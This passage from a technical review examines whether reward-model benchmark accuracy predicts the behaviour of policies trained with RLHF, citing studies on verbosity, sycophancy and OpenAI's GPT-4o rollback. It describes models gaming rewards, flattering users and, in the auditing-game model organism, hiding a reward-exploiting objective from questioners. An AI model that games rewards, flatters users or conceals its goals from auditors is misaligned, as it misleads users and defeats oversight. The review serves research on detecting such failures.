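Training against some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often did not improve the policy. These reward models had been built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu 3 line. Lowering the KL penalty did not fix this. Policies also did worse when the reward model had been trained on a different kind of prompt from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

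Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly, so the problem is not specific to RewardBench 2. However, because mixing tokenizers is hard to implement, all 17 reward models used the same tokenizer as the policy. The experiment therefore didn't test a reward model and policy from entirely different families.

A reward model's size can affect the trained policy in ways that accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't capture. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of several sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its scores by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much steadier with the 72-billion-parameter one. Policies trained with larger reward models did better on a chat evaluation, but a higher RewardBench score did not reliably mean a better policy.

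### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that scored almost the same on fixed pairs but had very different effects when used to train a policy. Both models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, Qwen3-14B was right on 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% of pairs, and RRM-32B on 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against each, and reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of chat, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

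The difference was in the reasons the judges gave. When a user is upset, a judge might correctly prefer a kind reply, but only because it contains a bulleted list. The verdict counts as correct on a fixed pair, but a policy trained on such verdicts would learn to write more lists. To detect this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and then check whether a judge's reasoning identified the same deciding factor. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on other reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

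They combined the two into a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reason are right. RRM-32B's score on HelpSteer3 is 74.7% × (1 − 0.590), or 30.6%, and Qwen3-14B's is 44.5%. The table compares how well plain accuracy and the fidelity score predicted the average quality of the policies trained with seven judges.

| Benchmark | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with fidelity score |
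|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 |

These figures depend heavily on RRM-32B. The policy scores that Lai and colleagues publish for the other six judges have a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.90 with the fidelity score. On the other two benchmarks, removing RRM-32B raises the correlation for accuracy to about 0.65. So the claim that accuracy is almost useless comes from one failure. That failure still matters because a developer who had chosen the judge with the higher accuracy on HelpSteer3 or RewardBench 2 would have ended up with the collapsed policy.

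The fidelity score has other limits. Two of the seven judges were trained to match reference explanations, which is close to what the score measures. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the test's references and graded the judges against them, so a judge that reasoned as Gemini does had an advantage. Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that there can be more than one valid reason for the same verdict on a pair. The score works only for judges that write out their reasoning, which ordinary reward models don't do.

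### Specialised tests with few reward models

Two further studies from 2026 asked whether a specialised benchmark predicts specialised results better than a general one.

*Personalized RewardBench* covers preferences that differ between users. In each pair, both responses are good in general, but only one meets the stated needs of the person who asked. The researchers compared six reward models on these pairs, then used each one for best-of-16 and PPO on a small Qwen policy. Another language model graded the resulting answers by whether they met each user's needs.

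The Spearman correlation between benchmark score and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two older sets of personal preferences did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The researchers conclude that their benchmark strongly predicts policy quality, but six reward models are too few to support this, since about one random ordering in four would give a correlation of 0.37 or higher. The paper's narrow error margins for each reward model's accuracy cover only the choice of test questions, not the main uncertainty, which comes from having so few reward models.

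One reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, accounts for most of the disagreement. It was the least accurate, at about 54%, yet its PPO policy came second with a score of 0.329, just below the top score of 0.333. Leaving it out raises the PPO correlation from 0.37 to 0.90. Training with either of two other reward models, both more than 65% accurate, made the policy worse than it was before training.

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Each pair contains a counsellor's reply from an existing case and a language model's reply with a subtle flaw, such as not listening. The benchmark's ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-16 results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported significance levels match a sample of nine reward models, and with so few, the gap between the two correlations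 could easily be due to chance.

The measure of quality is also weak. Zhou, Chen and colleagues scored each selected reply by its similarity to the counsellor's reply, using an automatic text measure that they describe as surface-level. Counsellors' replies are also the correct answers in the benchmark, so a reward model that recognised how counsellors write could do well on both measures without judging the quality of the counselling.

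### Why the correlations differ

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Some of the differences are also to be expected from each study's design, even if the underlying relation is always the same.

#### How different the reward models are

The correlation between accuracy and policy quality depends on how widely the reward models differ in accuracy. Suppose the correlation is 0.87 across a broad group. With everything else the same, including the variation in policy quality from other causes, it would fall to 0.51 in a group whose accuracies spread a third as widely, and to 0.33 in a group whose accuracies spread a fifth as widely.

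The results fit fairly well with the idea that correlations are higher when the models' scores vary more. Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and gave the highest correlation for best-of-N. The judges that Lai and colleagues tested were all between 73% and 76% accurate on HelpSteer3, so there was little variation in accuracy to correlate with anything else. A developer choosing among the top five entries on a leaderboard is also comparing models with similar scores, so the high correlations in broad studies don't apply to that choice.

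A second problem is that one unusual reward model can determine the result when the group is small, as RRM-32B and InternLM2-1.8B did. RRM-32B was fairly accurate but produced a bad policy, while InternLM2-1.8B was inaccurate but produced a good one.

#### Who decides what is good

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both labelled the test pairs and graded the policies, so any gap between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's success could come only from the optimisation. Frick and colleagues used a similar setup with people, in which visitors to the same website supplied the test votes and judged the trained policies. RewardBench's labels are based on other criteria, such as a known bug or a wrong answer, and a policy that improves by that standard may not win more votes.

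Averaging several evaluations creates a similar gap. Training a policy with one of Lai and colleagues' judges as the reward model raised the policy's score on a chat benchmark from 72.8 to 84.3 but lowered its score on a maths competition from 67.6 to 58.3. Whether this judge looks good on average depends on how many chat and maths tests are included.

#### How hard the training pushes

Best-of-N selects from responses that already exist, and every study with a large group of reward models found that accuracy predicts its results fairly well. The results for reinforcement learning are weaker and more varied. Wen and colleagues' correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61, and Malik and colleagues found almost no relation above a minimum level of quality. *Personalized RewardBench* is an exception, but the difference between 0.26 and 0.37 is not meaningful with only six reward models.

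Reinforcement learning also depends on properties of the reward model that pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that one is how widely its scores spread over the policy's own responses. Another is which responses it gets wrong. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors harm policy gradient training and others make almost no difference.

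A more accurate reward model can still help in reinforcement learning, particularly if the others have a known defect. *CleanRM* (2026) trained reward models on safety preferences with noisy labels, then used them to train two policies with GRPO. On one safety test, a Qwen3-8B policy scored 0.665 when the reward model had no correction for the noise. It scored 0.705 and 0.727 with two existing corrections, and higher still with the paper's own method. The corrected reward models produced safer policies on all three safety tests. However, the paper tested the correction of a known defect, and did not test whether small differences in accuracy among good reward models matter.

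#### How closely the prompts match

The test prompts in Frick and colleagues' study came from the same pool of Chatbot Arena votes as 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts, and visitors to that site then judged the policies. This match may be one reason accuracy on those votes predicted the policies' performance so well. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, changing the test prompts made accuracy a worse predictor of PPO results.

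A developer should test on prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, but not on the training prompts themselves, because reusing them would make the agreement look better than it is.

### Whether the test responses must come from the policy

Evidence conflicts on whether testing a reward model on the policy's own responses is the best way to predict how well the trained policy will perform. One might expect it to be, since training involves only those responses.

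Wen and colleagues tested the idea by building test sets whose responses all came from one model. The policy was Llama 3, and accuracy on its own responses had a correlation of 0.65 with PPO results. The correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60 for responses from Mistral, Qwen and Vicuna, and 0.61 for RewardBench's original mixture. Llama 3's slight advantage is about as large as the error margins. For best-of-N, accuracy on Llama 3's own responses predicted results least well, with a correlation of 0.64, against 0.75 for the original mixture. Wen and colleagues conclude that the quality of the responses matters more than which model wrote them. Frick and colleagues' best predictor is consistent with this, since it relied on votes about responses from 20 other chatbots.

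*Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained one reward model on response pairs written by the policy, Qwen3-8B, and another on pairs written by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labelled both sets and judged the final policies. After GRPO, the policy trained with the first reward model won 26.8% of comparisons, and the policy trained with the second won 22.4%. Training a reward model on both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on a health benchmark unchanged, so the extra wins may have come from style.

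*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained three judges, one each on responses from a weaker model, a stronger model and the policy itself. Every judge got better at new test pairs from its own source, but only the one trained on the policy's responses improved the policy. Testing each judge on pairs like its training pairs would therefore not have shown which one would improve the policy.

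Both sets of results can be right. Wen and colleagues' ten reward models were all trained on the same mixture of responses, so a model that was worse on Mistral's responses was probably worse on Llama's too, and any reasonable test set would rank them in a similar order. The reward models in the other two studies were trained on different sources. One of them could be accurate on responses like those in its training data but inaccurate on the policy's, and only a test on the policy's responses would have revealed this. Developers face the same problem when they compare reward models from different laboratories.

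Malik and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model should also share its base model with the policy, but Frick and colleagues' results do not. Frick and colleagues found that InternLM2-7B-Reward, from another family, produced the third-best Llama policy, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, built from a Llama model, produced no improvement. The two studies used different training methods, and a mismatch may do less harm under DPO, which uses only responses the policy has already written. Nobody has run both methods on the same set of matched and mismatched reward models.

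The table lists the main results. All correlations compare accuracy on fixed pairs with the quality of the optimised responses.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Judge of quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, each as gold in turn | Best-of-1,280 | Another reward model | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 (Spearman) |
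| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven standard evaluations | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine standard evaluations | Useful only for weak reward models |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Average of eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 (Pearson) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Best-of-16 | Language model with each user's needs | 0.26 (Spearman) |
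| *Personalized RewardBench* | The same 6 | PPO | Language model with each user's needs | 0.37 (Spearman) |
| Zhou, Chen and colleagues | 9 | Best-of-16 | Similarity to a counsellor's reply | 0.70 (Spearman) |

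## What only the trained policy can show

Correlations describe groups of reward models, but a developer more often has one reward model and one behaviour to worry about, with one result from a fixed-pair test and another from a training run. These two results can combine in four ways.

| Fixed-pair test | Trained policy | What the developer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the preference | Shows the behaviour | The reward model is the likely cause. Changing its scores and training again can confirm this |
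| Finds the preference | Does not show it | The preference exists, but this training run did not pass it on. Another run might |
| Finds nothing | Shows the behaviour | The cause lies outside the stored pairs, for example in the starting policy or in a second reward signal |
| Finds nothing | Does not show it | There is no sign of a problem among the behaviours that both tests measured |

### Both tests find it

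In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied a reward model built from Mistral 7B that relied heavily on style. It chose correctly on only 20.3% of a set of Chatbot Arena pairs in which style and people's preferences conflict. They trained two policies against it with GRPO, then edited the weights of the reward model's last layer to make it less sensitive to features such as length and sycophancy. The edit raised its accuracy on those pairs to 56.1%, and they trained both policies again with the edited model. Claude Sonnet 5 graded how needlessly wordy the policies' answers were.

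| Policy | Measure | Before training | Original reward model | Edited reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | Average words | 274 | 331 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Verbosity | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Average words | 301 | 318 | 291 |

The results in the last column make the case convincing because the edit changed only the reward model, and the policies became less wordy with no loss of judged quality. Sycophancy also fell, but it was rare to begin with, so the drop in verbosity is better evidence.

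The evidence can also arrive in the opposite order. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI was not alarmed at first. By GPT-5.4 the habit had grown, and 66.7% of the mentions came from the 2.5% of responses written in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Those responses mentioned goblins nearly eighty times as often per response as all others.

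OpenAI then compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for outputs on the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. This was in effect a fixed-pair test on the policy's own responses, but nobody had a reason to run it until the trained policy mentioned goblins often enough for people to notice. Even a tester who had guessed the right word might have used one of the other datasets and missed the preference.

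### Only the fixed-pair test finds it

The fixed-pair test may still be right despite this result, because the policy may almost never produce the behaviour, or another kind of response may score even higher. Best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model made some kinds of sycophancy less common.

Sometimes a policy doesn't show a planted preference because of chance. In *Behavioral Canaries*, the planted preferences affected the policies only weakly on average, but the effect varied widely between runs. On each of two datasets, the researchers trained 50 small policies with the planted preference and 50 without it, then set a threshold that only 10% of the policies without it exceeded. Of the policies trained with the preference, 67% exceeded the threshold on one dataset and 60% on the other. A developer who trained a single policy would have had a 33% or 40% chance of seeing nothing unusual,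 depending on the dataset. The researchers attribute the variation to randomness in training both the reward models and the policies, so some reward models may also have learned a weaker preference than others.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a milder case among their judge rubrics. An imagined judge that strongly prioritised mentorship chose the sycophantic response in 90% of the test scenarios, but the policy trained on the mentorship rubric agreed inappropriately no more often than one trained on a neutral rubric. The other 19 rubrics that emphasised a value all produced more inappropriate agreement than the neutral one.

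A preference may also have little effect on the scores of the responses the policy writes in training. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a preference for one animal, such as elephants. A small policy wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and the judge scored each list by how likely the judge itself would have been to write it. The rules of the task kept the animals' names out of the lists. Kim and Choi trained a second copy of the policy against a judge that preferred a different animal, and compared the two policies.

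After 80 steps, the policy's preferences had shifted towards the judge's animal in 18 of the 46 usable settings. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the policies' actual answers rarely changed. Kim and Choi could not establish a shift in the other 28 settings, although every judge had a favourite animal. Some judges had learned their preference from direct comparisons of the two animals. They still chose the right animal in new comparisons, which is what a fixed-pair test would check, but the preference affected their scores for the lists only a quarter to two fifths as strongly as usual.

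Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 steps, the policy had clearly shifted in six of twelve settings, but in two of those six it had moved away from the judge's preference. A judge's preference on pairs about one subject is therefore weak evidence of how training on prompts about another subject will change the policy, and it may not predict the direction of the change.

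### Only the trained policy shows it

The simplest explanation is that the behaviour was there before the reward model had any influence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports that SmolLM3, a small open model, agreed with users' stated opinions 91.8% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and 91.7% of the time once training was finished. Across three model families and three tests of sycophancy, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

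Comparing the trained policy with its starting point shows whether a behaviour was present before training. If it was, its persistence can still be evidence about the reward. Sharma and colleagues noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and argued that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out.

Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation can amplify a bias but not create one. If they are right, a behaviour that grew during training should have its source somewhere in the reward, though a tester can easily look for it in the wrong place.

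#### Several reward signals at once

Developers often train a policy on a weighted sum of several rewards. Suppose a primary reward model scores a correction of the bread user's mistake 1.0 above an agreeing reply, while a second signal, based on users' ratings, scores the agreeing reply 1.5 higher. The correction's combined score is 0.25 higher if the primary signal gets 70% of the weight, but 0.25 lower if the weight is split equally. Under the formula for the ideal trained policy, with β at 0.2, a policy that initially agreed 20% of the time would end up agreeing 7% of the time in the first case and 47% in the second. A fixed-pair test of the primary reward model gives the same good result in both cases.

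Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable responses. It called this an early assessment, and did not publish the weights or the effect of each change.

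A fixed-pair test could also have examined the combined reward signals. The tester would have had to add them up with their final weights and include pairs in which one reply wrongly agrees with the user. OpenAI doesn't mention such a test in its account. But the test would have covered only the rewards, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

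#### Behaviour that spreads to other prompts

A reward can also change behaviour on prompts it never scores. OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only to responses written with the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when later training reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4. A fixed-pair test on ordinary prompts would not have revealed this spread, because the Nerdy reward was not used in training on those prompts.

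*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect with answer positions. Training on maths questions rewarded the models for choosing option A. Several then chose option A more often on general-knowledge questions not used in training. Later training without the bias helped only some of the models.

The most striking example is one that researchers built on purpose. In early 2025 a group at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams of people to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe that experiment and repeated it with Llama 3.3 70B:

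1. They trained the model on invented documents that describe about fifty biases that reward models supposedly have. One is a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and another is a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. They sampled several responses to each prompt and gave each response one point for every bias it exploited. DPO then trained the model on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses.
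3. They held five of the biases out of this step by removing any response that exploited one of the five, or that had an opportunity to.
4. More DPO taught the model not to reveal its objective when someone questioned it.

After the second step, the model exploited both the biases it had trained on and the held-out ones more often. The training pairs had been filtered to contain no preference for the held-out biases, so a tester who looked for one in those pairs should have found nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The setup made this much easier, because the documents in the first step also described the held-out biases, and the model wrote many of the training responses under a system prompt telling it to maximise its score. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can generalise in this way, but not how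 often this happens in ordinary training.

Seeing all of the preference data isn't enough to know what a policy will learn. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracked the values OLMo 3 expressed at each stage of training and found that safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. After DPO, the model had also begun to validate a user's psychosis. The training pair with the most influence on that behaviour favoured compliance over refusal, but other pairs favoured refusal, and the individual pairs didn't show which preference the model would learn. When the researchers tried to predict such changes from the data alone, they did better than chance, but they call the results somewhat inconclusive.

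#### Long conversations and tool use

A stored pair usually ends after one response, but in a real conversation the user's next message depends on what the policy has just written. If the bread user keeps insisting on dry air, and the policy can either hold firm or give way in each reply, there are 1,024 possible conversations after ten replies, and a tester would have to write the user's side of all of them.

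Tool use creates the same difficulty. When a policy repairs a program, it edits a file, runs the tests and reads the results, which depend on the edit. A tester can have the reward model compare two complete stored records of this work, but the records will contain only the mistakes of the policy that produced them.

This matters especially for sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement about the GPT-4o update, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

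Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how preceding text affects 14 finished models by giving them the same questions with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A long earlier conversation that revealed something about a person raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, while an equally long one about maths and science lowered it by 1.5. A test on bare prompts would miss these differences.

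The researchers wrote all this text in advance so that every model received the same input. That made the comparison fair, but it limited the experiment to the last reply. The experiment can't show whether a model's own flattery in the early turns makes the later turns worse.

### Neither test finds it

In *Behavioral Canaries*, a reward model trained without the planted data had almost no bias towards the planted response, and the measured effect centred on zero in policies trained without that data. The result is convincing because the researchers knew exactly which behaviour to look for.

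Before its release, the GPT-4o update seemed to have no serious problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and none of the evaluations that OpenAI required before a release measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

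All of these checks examined the trained model, so the episode is as much a failure of end-to-end evaluation as a reason to do it. The comparison test had another weakness. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and training for the update had used the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please the people who give those ratings would be expected to do well.

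### What a training run leaves unclear

A trained policy comes from one algorithm, one starting policy and one stopping point, and changing any of them can change the result. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses from the same data. This made the model exploit the held-out biases less than before, whereas DPO made it exploit them more. They suspect that their filter missed some responses that could have used a held-out bias but did not, which supervised fine-tuning would have taught the model to imitate.

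In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reward model's effect depended on the starting policy. The same reward model raised Qwen's verbosity score by 0.21 and Llama's by only 0.04, but it raised sycophancy less in Qwen (0.02) than in Llama (0.05). A developer who had tested only one policy would have misjudged at least one of the two biases.

Stopping training early can hide an effect. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' runs, the gap in inappropriate agreement between rubrics that emphasised a value and their opposites was 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 at the end.

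Repeating the training run reduces the role of chance but multiplies the compute needed. In *Behavioral Canaries*, 67% of the affected policies and 10% of the clean ones exceeded the threshold. At those rates, if a developer trains five policies on an affected reward model, the chance that none exceeds the threshold is only 0.4%, but five policies trained on a clean reward model would produce at least one false alarm 41% of the time. Telling the two cases apart reliably takes many more runs. The researchers trained 100 policies per dataset, with base models of only about 2 billion parameters.

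A policy's behaviour doesn't show whether the reward or the training is at fault. OpenAI could therefore see that its models' answers mentioned goblins, but it had to compare the rewards of paired outputs to find the cause. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which also mentioned goblins.

The policy may also be hard to examine. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model to conceal its objective, it almost never admitted that objective to an automated questioner, even when the questioner already knew it. The model kept exploiting the biases at about the same rate, so a tester who knew which biases to measure could still have detected them in its answers. A reward model's scores on stored responses don't depend on what the policy reveals.

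Finally, a policy can learn only from the responses it writes during training. Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to a bad response that the policy writes once in a million attempts. A run that samples 320,000 responses has a 73% chance of never producing it, in which case the trained policy will look fine. If the developer reuses the reward model with a policy that writes such a response once in 20,000 attempts, the same run will produce about 16 of them and reward every one. A stored pair containing that response would have exposed the problem before either run, if someone had thought to include it.
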